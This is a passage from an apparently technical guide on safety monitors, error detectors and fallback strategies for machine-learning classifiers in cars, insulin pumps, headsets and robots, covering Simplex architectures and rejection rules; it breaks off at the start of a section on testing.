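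Those rates would cause many false alarms in a device that rarely makes mistakes. If 30% of movements contain an error, about 69% of the detector's alarms are correct. If only 5% do, about 22% are correct, and the rest interrupt movements that were going well.

Most of the evidence also comes from staged errors. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots, most of which simulated the robot's mistakes, and found average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. A real mistake may be smaller or develop more gradually, which could make the brain's response harder to recognise.

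Recordings from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, may give an earlier warning. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes a classifier that detects periods of poor control while people use a brain-computer interface. The analysis suggests that users may predict that a movement will go off course before it does. Using the detector to limit errors raised the success rate, most of all for people who started with poor control.

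These methods depend on the person noticing that something is wrong. *Feel Your Reach* describes the scalp signal as appearing when users realise that the interface has made a mistake. A user who tries to close a robot hand will notice if it stays open, but a driver who hasn't seen a pedestrian will not notice that the car has failed to brake. This detector would therefore miss one of the most dangerous suppressed interventions.

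### Why checking positive outputs cannot restore a missed action

Some detectors check only the outputs that trigger an intervention. *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* describes one in a hand exoskeleton for a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The exoskeleton measures electrical activity in his muscles and closes his hand when it detects that he is trying to grasp. He wanted a sensitive device, saying it should "help and not do nothing".

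The researchers tuned his classifier for high sensitivity, but the hand then sometimes closed while he was resting. They trained a second network to check the muscle signal after each detection and stop a mistaken grasp within 500 milliseconds. On recorded test data, this cut the false alarm rate (the share of resting periods mistaken for grasp attempts) from 5.4% to 0.4%.

The second network runs only after the first stage detects an attempted grasp. If the first stage misses the attempt, the second has nothing to check and the hand stays open. The same limit applies to any detector that checks only positive outputs:

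recall of the whole loop = classifier's recall × share of correct positives that the detector accepts

That share can't exceed 100%, so the detector can lower recall but never raise it. If the detector rejects a "low" label for a headset wearer whose sickness is high, the system may also suppress the intervention instead of making the wrong one.

Such a detector is still useful if the designer makes the classifier more sensitive to compensate. In this invented example, the detector accepts 98% of correct positives and 10% of false ones.

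| Classifier setting | Recall without detector | False alarms without detector | Recall with detector | False alarms with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 1% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive | 97% | 5% | 95.1% | 0.5% |

The sensitive classifier with the detector misses about 5% of hazards, compared with 20% for the strict classifier alone, and raises half as many false alarms. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the extra hazards that a sensitive setting finds are usually less obvious, and the detector is also more likely to reject them.

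The arrangement suits a hand exoskeleton because the wearer can usually open the hand again after a mistaken grasp. A defibrillator would have to finish the check while it charged, because a check after the shock would come too late.

### Predicting that a network has missed someone

To restore an intervention that the classifier wrongly suppressed, a detector must also check negative outputs, which contain much less evidence. A camera system that misses a pedestrian produces no box, label or score for that person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a predictor that assesses the whole image and estimates whether YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects, has missed at least one person.

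The predictor works in four steps:

1. It takes the activity from three internal layers of YOLOv8, which deal with small, medium and large objects.
2. It runs the same image through a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images.
3. It converts the results from the two networks into two lists of 64 numbers, called vectors.
4. It compares the vectors and rejects the image if they differ too much.

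The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The predictor accepts an image if the similarity is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 32 degrees. To train it, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled each training image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed anyone and "safe" otherwise. Training moved the two vectors closer together for safe images and further apart for unsafe ones.

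The predictor's limit was set so that it would wrongly reject 5% of safe images. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found, first in all images, then in only the accepted ones. The last column is for detectors that look for unfamiliar data instead of predicting failures.

| Images | All images | Accepted by the failure predictor | Accepted by the best novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
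| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Average of six unfamiliar styles, including bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 missed many people in images that looked much like its training data, so the novelty detectors barely helped. The failure predictor did much better because it was trained on examples of YOLOv8's misses.

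That advantage largely disappeared on unfamiliar styles such as cartoons and sketches. YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people in the unfamiliar images that the predictor accepted. The predictor should in theory reject such images by default, because two unrelated 64-number vectors almost never point in similar directions. The paper's conclusion reports 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the results support that figure only for familiar ones. For a car, the modest improvement in bad weather matters more than the result for cartoons.

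The 84.5% figure reflects higher recall because the predictor removes many images with missed people from the count. YOLOv8 doesn't find any more people, and those in the removed images still need protection. The predictor cannot show where those people are, and it treats a missed person in the far distance like one directly ahead.

Correct rejections also limit what the system can do, but the 5% false alarm rate doesn't count them. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends measuring three things: the safety a monitor adds, the hazards that remain, and how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job. Suppose half of all images contain a missed person and the predictor catches 60% of those. It then rejects 30% of all images correctly and another 2.5% by mistake. A security camera could send these images to a guard, but a car can't brake for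 about a third of the images it processes.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they expect the second large network to add considerable computing time. They suggest checking only some of the images in a video. If a camera takes ten images a second and the predictor checks every tenth one, a miss can go unchecked for almost a second. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres in one second, which is more than the 10.7 metres it needs to brake to a stop.

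### The tampering detector in the headset

Kundu and colleagues also checked signals inside a classifier, but to catch tampering. Small deliberate changes to the sensor data cut the sickness classifier's accuracy. The changed readings often stayed within the normal range, so a simple check on the sensor input could miss them. The team's detector instead examines how much each input contributed to the predicted label.

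These contributions are called feature attributions, and the headset system calculates them with SHAP. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who worked together. A feature's attribution is its average effect on the score across every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose the score for "high" sickness is 0.2 without information on eye openness or head rotation, 0.5 with eye openness alone, 0.3 with head rotation alone and 0.8 with both. Eye openness raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. Head rotation likewise adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its attribution is 0.2. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.6. The number of combinations doubles with every extra feature, so Kundu and colleagues used an approximation for neural networks.

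On clean data from Simulation 2021, eye-tracking features had the most influence on the label. After tampering, head-tracking features became much more important. The researchers labelled sets of attributions as clean or tampered and trained a second classifier to tell them apart. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the best of the three types they tried. Its accuracy depended on which sickness classifier it was checking.

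| Sickness classifier | Detector accuracy, Simulation 2021 | Detector accuracy, Gameplay |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87% | 92% |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 82% | 95% |
| LSTM with convolutional layers | 90% | 94% |

The paper's introduction gives 90% and 94%, but the headset ran the LSTM trained on Simulation 2021, for which the figure is 87%.

In the user study, the detector reduced average discomfort during an attack from 4.89 to 1.91, close to the 1.89 measured with no attack. Two participants said the protection helped only sometimes.

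A detector with 87% accuracy could still cause trouble in ordinary use, when attacks are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 87% of clean windows and 87% of tampered ones. In a ten-minute session without an attack, at one window a second, it would reject 78 of 600 clean windows. If 1% of windows were tampered with, only about 6% of its rejections would be correct. The system shows the wearer a warning for each detected attack, so false alarms could become a nuisance. The discomfort scores don't measure how often false alarms occurred.

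Kundu and colleagues trained the detector to separate tampered data from clean data, which is a narrower task than catching wrong labels. A clean window still counts as clean when the sickness classifier mislabels it, so the detector isn't trained to reject the 9% of clean Simulation 2021 samples that the LSTM misclassifies. When the detector catches a tampered window, the system discards it, which removes the false label but does not supply the true one.

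#### The delay in the cloud

SHAP needs so much computing that Kundu and colleagues moved it from the headset to remote servers. They report that the sickness classifier takes 0.0018 seconds, but they give no time for the detector, which has to send the data, calculate the attributions, run the second classifier and return the result. The full delay could be hundreds of times longer than 0.0018 seconds.

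The designer can then make the headset wait for the result, which delays every intervention, including correct ones. Alternatively, the headset can act immediately and reverse the intervention after a warning, though the wearer will briefly see the wrong picture. Either approach might be acceptable for sickness that builds up over seconds or minutes. A car with 0.8 seconds left to brake could not wait for a server that might respond slowly or lose its connection.

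Kundu and colleagues assume that the attacker can access both the headset's local system and the cloud. Someone who can change the sensor data on its way to a server might also be able to block or change the detector's output. They did not test an attack on the detector itself.

#### Attacks outside the training data

The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same three known types of attack. They acknowledge that it may miss new types, and the 82 to 95% figures don't measure how often it would. A better test would be to train the detector on two of the types and measure how well it recognises the third. That would still not cover an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep the attributions looking normal.

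The system adds the attributions to its stored examples whenever it detects an attack. This could help it recognise variations on attacks it already catches. But it also stores false alarms as attacks, and it never labels the attacks it misses as attacks. Someone would have to check the examples to stop the detector from learning its own mistakes.

### Monitors that check insulin commands

A monitor for insulin pumps avoids some of these problems by checking the controller's command instead of the reasoning behind it. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) places the monitor between the controller and the pump. The monitor compares the command to increase, decrease, stop or continue insulin with the glucose reading, its rate of change, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and how that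 amount is changing.

The monitor has 12 rules. In simplified form, they include:

- If glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is low and falling, the command must not reduce insulin.
- If glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is high, the command must not increase insulin.
- If glucose is below a safety limit, the command must stop insulin.

Breaking the first rule risks too little insulin, and breaking either of the others risks too much. The monitor therefore identifies the type of hazard, and the type determines the correction. When the researchers trained ordinary machine-learning monitors to identify the type too, those monitors missed more hazards.

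The limits for "low" and "high" active insulin differ between people, so Zhou and colleagues fitted them to each patient using simulated faults. In three patients, the monitor missed 21 to 28% of hazardous samples when it used limits fitted to other people, and at most 2% when it used personal limits. A new user would need several days of data, or a good simulation, before the monitor performed at its best.

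The researchers tested the monitor with two pump controllers and 20 simulated patients. They introduced 882 faults per patient, such as freezing a value or setting the dose to its maximum, and followed each for about 12 hours without meals or exercise. They compared four monitors. All four used the same correction, which gave no insulin if there was a risk of too much and a fixed maximum dose if there was a risk of too little.

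| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with personal limits | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Glucose model that predicts one step ahead | 4.3% | 123 |

The glucose model usually warned too late for the correction to work, and it may have caused nearly as many hazards as it prevented. On one of the two simulators, about 2,990 runs became hazardous without a monitor, and 4.3% of those is about 130.

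The decision tree gave the earliest warnings, but it raised false alarms in at least 56% of the runs that stayed safe. Its unnecessary corrections caused the most new hazards. The rule-based monitor raised false alarms in 10 to 12% of safe runs, and few of those alarms did harm. It gave about two hours' warning on average and added 0.25 milliseconds to each five-minute control cycle.

Detecting a hazard was much easier than preventing it. The rule-based monitor warned of the hazard in about 99% of hazardous runs but prevented it in only 54%. A pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove a dose already in the body or supply sugar, so even a correct warning may come too late. Reporting only the detector's accuracy would therefore greatly overstate its benefit.

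#### KnowSafe: predicting further ahead

The 2023 successor, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues), improves both the warning and the correction. It uses networks trained to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes and the next two hours. If either forecast enters a dangerous range, the system plans a path back to a safe level and calculates the doses needed to follow it. It limits how quickly glucose may change, because a sudden correction could be impossible or harmful.

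KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of hazards in 6,545 simulated runs. It raised false alarms in 5.4% of another 11,095 runs that would have stayed safe, but its corrections caused no new hazards. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 0.7% of the hazardous runs and never below 54 mg/dL, the level at which low glucose becomes more serious. Forecasting took 46.5 milliseconds and planning a correction took another 54, a negligible delay in a five-minute cycle.

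The 92.8% and 54% figures come from different sets of simulations with different definitions of a hazard, so the gap between them doesn't measure the improvement. A fairer comparison is with a rule-based system that prevented 50.9% of hazards in the same tests as KnowSafe. A version with KnowSafe's forecasts but without its path planning prevented 88.5%, so the planning contributed only a small part of the gain.

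No patient used either monitor in these tests. Zhou and colleagues checked KnowSafe's glucose forecasts against data from real patients, but those data contain too few dangerous events to test its corrections. The simulated patients also ate no meals, although food is one of the main causes of unexpected glucose changes.

### Why a detector can fail with the classifier

Both insulin monitors use the same glucose readings as the controller, and both studies assume that something else protects those readings. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 230 but the sensor reads 60. The controller stops insulin when the patient needs it, and the monitor allows this because its rules require insulin to stop at that reading. If the controller had continued insulin, the monitor would have stopped it. A fault like the falsely low readings from some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could therefore cause the monitor,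 as well as the controller, to withhold insulin the patient needs.

For any detector, the chance of an error getting through is

P(classifier wrong) × P(detector accepts the output | classifier wrong)

The second probability must come from cases in which the classifier was wrong, not from the detector's accuracy on all inputs. If a classifier misses 10% of hazards and a detector fails to flag 10% of those misses, 1% of hazards get past both. But if darkness causes half of the misses and the detector never catches those, 5% of hazards get through in the dark. If the detector still fails to flag 10% of the other misses, another 0.5% get through, for a total of 5.5%.

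*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends analysing how well the architecture separates a sensor from the guard that checks it, particularly if both rely on similar input data. It also describes keeping machine learning out of the guard as reasonable, since the guard needs stronger evidence of reliability than the component it checks. A simple rule about distance may be easier to verify than another neural network, but if it uses the same camera image as the component it checks, it will also miss a person hidden by glare.

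Separate sensors can also share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communications, calibration and power as things that apparently redundant components may share. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen doesn't protect against the dirt, and two different sensors can fail together if they share a power supply.

KnowSafe partly addressed the problem by adding a check on the sensor. The check compares each glucose reading with a prediction based on earlier readings and insulin doses, and keeps a cumulative sum of the differences. If the sum reaches its limit, the system replaces the suspect readings with estimates based on older, trusted data. With compromised sensors, KnowSafe prevented 88.7% of hazards instead of 92.8%, because the estimates contained errors and the sensor check left less time for a correction. The share of runs with glucose below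 70 rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

This check can catch a sudden change, but a sensor that has read low since the patient put it on might pass, because the earlier readings are low too. A fingertip blood test uses a different sample and a different sensor, so it could reveal the error, but it takes effort from the patient and can't run every five minutes.

A detector built without information about the classifier is more independent, but it can't learn the classifier's particular weaknesses, as the novelty detectors' results on ordinary photographs showed. A Simplex design pairs a complex learned system with a simpler safety layer that engineers can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines how far the safety layer can use the learned system without losing its guarantee. In a car, the safety layer might check for obstacles that the learned system has missed. The safety layer would make better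 decisions if it also used the learned system's estimate of the lanes, because an obstacle in the next lane usually needs no emergency braking.

The paper proves that the safety layer can use the lane estimate and keep its guarantee against missed obstacles, as long as the lane estimate doesn't depend on the obstacle detection it helps to check. The guarantee doesn't cover a failure of the lane estimate. Lane estimation and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, so glare could cause the system to miss an obstacle and misplace the lane. The safety layer might then find the obstacle but put it in the next lane, as Uber's software repeatedly did with the woman in Tempe.

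## Decide what happens when the detector fires

When a detector rejects a label, the system still needs a fallback for the brake, pump or display, which may be to leave the actuator alone. Rejecting a label is therefore an action with its own row in the cost matrix, and its cost depends on the true state.

Kundu and colleagues designed the headset's system to discard any window that the detector rejects, so a rejected window triggers nothing, just as if the classifier had predicted "none".

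| Wearer's true state | Predicted | If the detector accepts | If the detector rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Wrong intervention | Suppressed intervention |
| High | None | Suppressed intervention | Suppressed intervention |
| None | High | Unneeded intervention | Correct |
| High | High | Correct | Suppressed intervention |
| None | None | Correct | Correct |

Discarding the window clearly helps only when the wearer is well and would have received an unnecessary mitigation. If the classifier labels a very sick wearer "low", discarding the window replaces the wrong intervention, a mild blur, with none, which is an improvement only if the blur is worse than no change. If the classifier was right about a very sick wearer, discarding the window creates a new error by withholding a mitigation the wearer needs.

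This does little harm if the next clean window arrives soon, because sickness builds up slowly. But if an attack spoiled every window for two minutes, no new mitigation would be triggered in that time, even with a perfect detector. The volunteers' low discomfort scores suggest they still got enough help, perhaps because some windows passed.

### The cost of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 inputs and gets 50 wrong. If the detector rejects 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the 950 correct ones, it rejects 45 wrong labels and 95 correct ones. So 68% of the 140 rejections are of correct labels.

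The cost of those rejections depends on the fallback. The table reuses the invented costs of 10 for a suppressed intervention, 30 for a wrong one and 2 for an unneeded one. It compares doing nothing with a mild intervention that costs 4 if the person needed help, because it helps only partly, and 1 if they did not.

| What the classifier did | Decisions | Rejected | Cost without detector | Cost if fallback is nothing | Cost if fallback is mild |
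|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly triggered an intervention | 200 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 80 |
| Correctly triggered nothing | 750 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Triggered the wrong intervention | 20 | 18 | 600 | 240 | 132 |
| Suppressed a needed intervention | 20 | 18 | 200 | 200 | 92 |
| Triggered an unneeded intervention | 10 | 9 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 820 | 642 | 390 |

If the fallback is to do nothing, the loop loses 20 needed interventions that the classifier had got right. Wrong interventions fall from 20 to 2, but suppressed ones rise from 20 to 58. The total cost falls only because a wrong intervention costs three times as much as a suppressed one. If both cost 10, the total would rise from 420 without the detector to 602 with it. With this fallback and a suppressed intervention still costing 10, the detector reduces the total only if a wrong intervention costs more than about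 20.

The mild intervention does better because a rejection is evidence that the person needs help. The person needed help in 56 of the 140 rejected decisions (40%), compared with 240 of all 1,000 decisions (24%). After a rejection, doing nothing costs 4 on average and the mild intervention costs 2.2. Doing nothing would be better only if the mild intervention cost more than 4 when the person didn't need help.

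Doing nothing after a rejection also means that most rejections have no effect. In 93 of the 140, the classifier's prediction would have led to no action anyway.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for when to reject a label dates from a 1970 paper by Chow. It gives an error a cost of 1, a correct label a cost of 0 and a rejection a fixed cost *c*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, accepting it costs 1 − *p* on average. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, so the rule is to reject when

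*p* < 1 − *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. The system predicts "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, predicts "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as 0.96.

Chow's rule, like the threshold for intervening, depends on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real classifier provides.

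A fixed rejection cost suits a task such as sorting post, where each rejected envelope costs about the same for a clerk to read. It fails in a mitigation loop because the cost of the fallback depends on the situation.

Whether to accept a label depends partly on what the true state could be if the label is wrong. Suppose the patient may have condition A, condition B or neither, and the fallback is to do nothing. If the probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the expected loss is 12 for treating A and 10 for doing nothing, so the loop should reject the label. If they are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for neither, the expected loss is 0.8 for treating A and 6 for doing nothing, so the loop should accept it. Chow's rule can't separate these cases, because the top probability is 0.6 in both.

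Whether to take another reading also depends on the time left before the deadline. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres during the 0.2 seconds its software takes for another reading, and it needs 10.7 metres to stop. The delay makes little difference if an obstacle is 30 metres away, but it makes a crash unavoidable if the obstacle is 12 metres away.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) analyses this kind of choice, in which waiting brings better information but removes options. It measures two gains against a baseline plan of waiting and then carrying out an action chosen in advance. The first is the most that acting now could gain, and the second is the gain from choosing the action after the new information arrives. Waiting is at least as good as acting now if the second gain is at least as large as the first. Both gains depend on the current state and the stage of the episode.

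A rejection also does more harm when it follows others. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes can skip one adjustment with little harm, but after 12 rejections in a row it has gone an hour without responding to the patient's glucose level.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the rejection cost can vary by input. A loop can use this version if the input includes the time left and the number of recent rejections. A simpler method adds a row to the cost matrix for each fallback and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost at that moment.

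### Seven fallbacks

| Fallback | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The hazard grows slowly and a later decision can still prevent the harm | The harm will come before the next decision |
| Keep the last action | The state changes slowly and the last action was right | The last action came from the same error, or its effects build up |
| Read the sensor again | Time remains and the cause will soon pass | The deadline is close or the cause persists |
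| Use the mildest intervention | It helps in every state that needs help and does little harm in the others | Different states need opposite actions |
| Switch to a simpler proven controller | It takes over while it can still prevent the harm | The switch comes too late, or both controllers use the same bad data |
| Stop | The system is stable at rest and in a safe place | It falls, drops a load or blocks someone |
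| Ask a person | The system can wait safely for an answer | The answer comes too late or the person lacks information |

Whether a fallback is safe can depend on the actuator and on what the user is doing. Keeping the last action stops a headset's picture from flickering, but an insulin pump that kept delivering a raised dose for an hour could cause dangerously low blood sugar. In a powered leg, keeping the current settings is usually harmless in the middle of a level walk but dangerous at the top of a staircase.

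*Synergistic Simplex* gives an example of a mild intervention. An earlier design braked to a full stop for any obstacle in view that the learned software had missed. The newer one brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. In simulated tests with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the earlier design braked and stalled, while the newer one completed the route without a collision. The roads had no other traffic and the obstacles did not move, so the tests don't show how well releasing the throttle works if an obstacle suddenly enters the car's lane.

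A mild intervention isn't a safe compromise when the possible situations call for opposite actions. When a patient's glucose may be either very low or very high, even a small dose of insulin is harmful if the glucose is very low. The Cruise car would still have dragged the woman if it had pulled over more slowly.

### Act on the riskiest plausible state

A loop can sometimes keep using a doubtful estimate by allowing for its likely error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle. Camera software estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's position in its lane. A second network takes these estimates and produces a set of true states that could have led to them. The system then passes the riskiest state in the set to the ordinary controller.

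For example, if the camera estimates a gap of 20 metres but the true gap could be from 14 to 24 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 14. When the estimates are reliable, the range is narrow, so the correction barely changes how the car drives.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the camera software alone, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 runs took an average of 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by crawling or stopping.

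Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the true state falling outside the predicted set. On test data, the set included the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller probably mattered too, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller and none involved the one with the simplest steering method.

The method requires the designer to rank states by risk so that any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Braking for a short gap meets this condition because it also prevents a collision if the gap is longer, even if the braking is then unnecessary. Insulin dosing does not meet it, because stopping insulin is right at a glucose level of 60 mg/dL and wrong at 250 mg/dL, so no single riskiest state gives an action that is safe at both levels.

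### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which lets a system use a controller that nobody can fully verify. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee;
- a simple controller that can keep the system safe, though it may do little else;
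- a monitor that decides which of the two commands the actuator.

The complex controller normally runs the system. When the monitor detects that the system is close to a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover, it switches to the simple controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities. A backup that can only brake may be enough for a car, even though it can't complete a journey.

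The monitor doesn't need to know whether the classifier's label is right. It needs to know the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as possible. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the rover needs this distance to stop:

braking distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

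A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. For the car at 50 km/h, the limit is again 10.7 metres.

The monitor has to switch before the car reaches that limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the region by the most the state can change in one time step. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 1.4 metres between checks, so the limit becomes 12.1 metres.

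The switch also takes time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) measured an average of 96 milliseconds for a vehicle to switch from a remote planner to its own. At the same speed, the vehicle travels another 1.3 metres in that time. Keeping the backup planner running at a low rate shortened the switch.

#### A pendulum with two controllers

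Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for a pole that pivots on the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network keeps the pole upright, and a standard control formula is the backup. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into one number:

instability index = **x**ᵀ*P***x**

Here **x** is the list of angles and speeds, measured from the balanced position, and *P* is a matrix of weights. The researchers chose *P* so that the backup should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1. To avoid rapid switching, it returns to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. In a test with a hard push, the backup steadied the pole before the network took over again.

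The monitor also switches if the network's output is late. In 10,000 samples, the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control cycle.

The monitor checks only the current state, so a single bad command could push the pole out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacts. The researchers accepted this risk because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

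Simplex is harder to use when engineers have no reliable model of the system. They can calculate a car's braking distance from physics, but have no comparable formula for the point at which a wearer's nausea becomes too severe for a headset to relieve.

#### Ask the complex controller to try again

A backup that takes over at every problem can make the system much less useful. *Synergistic Simplex* adds a step before the override. The safety layer sends the complex controller the limit its command would break and requests another command. If the new command is safe, the system uses it. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

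The paper proves that the final command is always safe if the safety check never passes an unsafe command and the backup always has a safe one available. In simulation, a car whose planner could use this information often drove past an obstacle instead of stopping. But the second attempt takes time, so the monitor has to flag the problem earlier than it would for an immediate override.

### When the fallback keeps activating

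A fallback can be safe each time it is used and still fail over a whole episode. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that could make it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its allowance for the trip. When a monitor rejected a command, the car fell back on keeping its lane and slowing down. They tested each monitor in 108 runs.

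| Monitor | Fallbacks per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 1.4 | 44% |
| Collision avoidance | 49.6 | 40% |
| Current route rules only | 30.3 | 44% |
| Predicted driving safety and route | 5.4 | 73% |

The monitor that checked only the current route rules used the fallback about 30 times per run and gained nothing, because it often acted after the trip had become impossible. The predictive monitor needed far fewer fallbacks because it rejected bad commands earlier. When it predicted one step ahead, it used 16.8 fallbacks per run and succeeded in 52% of runs. With four steps, it used 5.2 and succeeded in 72%. But the four-step version also rejected 8% of good commands in runs without faults, compared with 1% for the one-step version.

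Thirty runs with the predictive monitor still failed, even though the fallback activated in every one. Detection was late or absent in only nine, so a better detector alone would probably not have prevented most of the other 21 failures. Those runs needed a fallback that could do more than slow down, such as planning a new route.

A designer can limit how many times a loop repeats one fallback before it tries another. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that tries four fallbacks in order: stop, reverse to the last state in which it had a safe action, search for a new plan using more computation, and ask a person to take control. The paper also recommends reporting the collision rate together with how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping constantly isn't useful.

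### When stopping is not enough

Some machines are unstable at rest. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. They also describe the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop. A robot arm holding a heavy load may drop it if the power goes off, so the designer has to choose how the machine stops as well as when.

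A stopped car is stable, but it may be in a dangerous place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow streets and blocked traffic. In Austin in 2026, one reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. The researchers looked for cases in which something went wrong, so the list can't show how often stops cause harm. But it does show that a stop can endanger someone the car's sensors never detected, even when the passengers are safe.

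The San Francisco case also shows that testing a fallback on one vehicle can miss how it affects traffic when many vehicles use it. A shared cause, such as bad weather or a lost connection, can make many cars stop at once, and ten stopped cars may close a street where one may leave room to pass.

The Cruise car was trying to reach a stop of this kind, called a "minimal risk condition". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count such a stop as a safe state if its risk is above the accepted limit. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites a proposal to judge these stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how reliably someone resolves them. A car stopped on a motorway for 30 minutes has roughly ten times the exposure of one moved after three minutes, so faster recovery can reduce the risk as much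 as fewer stops.

The last fallback may also have the least evidence to support it. *AutoAgent0 (2026)* describes a driving system that verifies each recovery manoeuvre before using it. If none passes, the system brakes cautiously, without the assurance that verification provides.

### Asking a person

A person can use information that the loop lacks, but needs time to understand the situation. If they take five seconds to respond, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover could take longer than the remaining safety margin. The system usually has to use another fallback, such as stopping, before it asks a person.

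Kröger and Brettin examined what a remote operator must do after an automated car stops. The operator must find out why it stopped, check whether the cause is gone, assess the traffic and the passengers, and decide whether the car should stay, move a short distance or rejoin the road. The operator may be watching several vehicles and may have had little to do before the alarm. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely under these conditions, although experience may reduce them.

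Their list of nearly 30 reasons for a stop includes a lost radio connection. When that happens, the remote operator may be unable to see through the car's cameras or send it a command, so the car needs a fallback that works without outside help.

Asking a person also causes more delay when other cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this with a penalty for each case sent to an expert and a holding cost for every case in the queue. In the 1,000-decision example, at one decision a second, the detector produces 140 rejections in about 17 minutes. If a person needs 10 seconds to review each one, every 1,000 seconds brings 1,400 seconds of work, and one reviewer can never catch up. Two reviewers could keep up on average, but a burst of rejections would still cause delays. The designer could send people only the cases in which a mistake would be serious and the loop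 can safely wait, and use an automatic fallback for the rest.

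## Test the whole loop before and after release

A classifier, a detector and a fallback can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. The detector may fire too late for the fallback to work, or the fallback may change what the sensors measure next. The designer therefore has to test the whole loop, starting with tests that can't hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
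|---|---|---|
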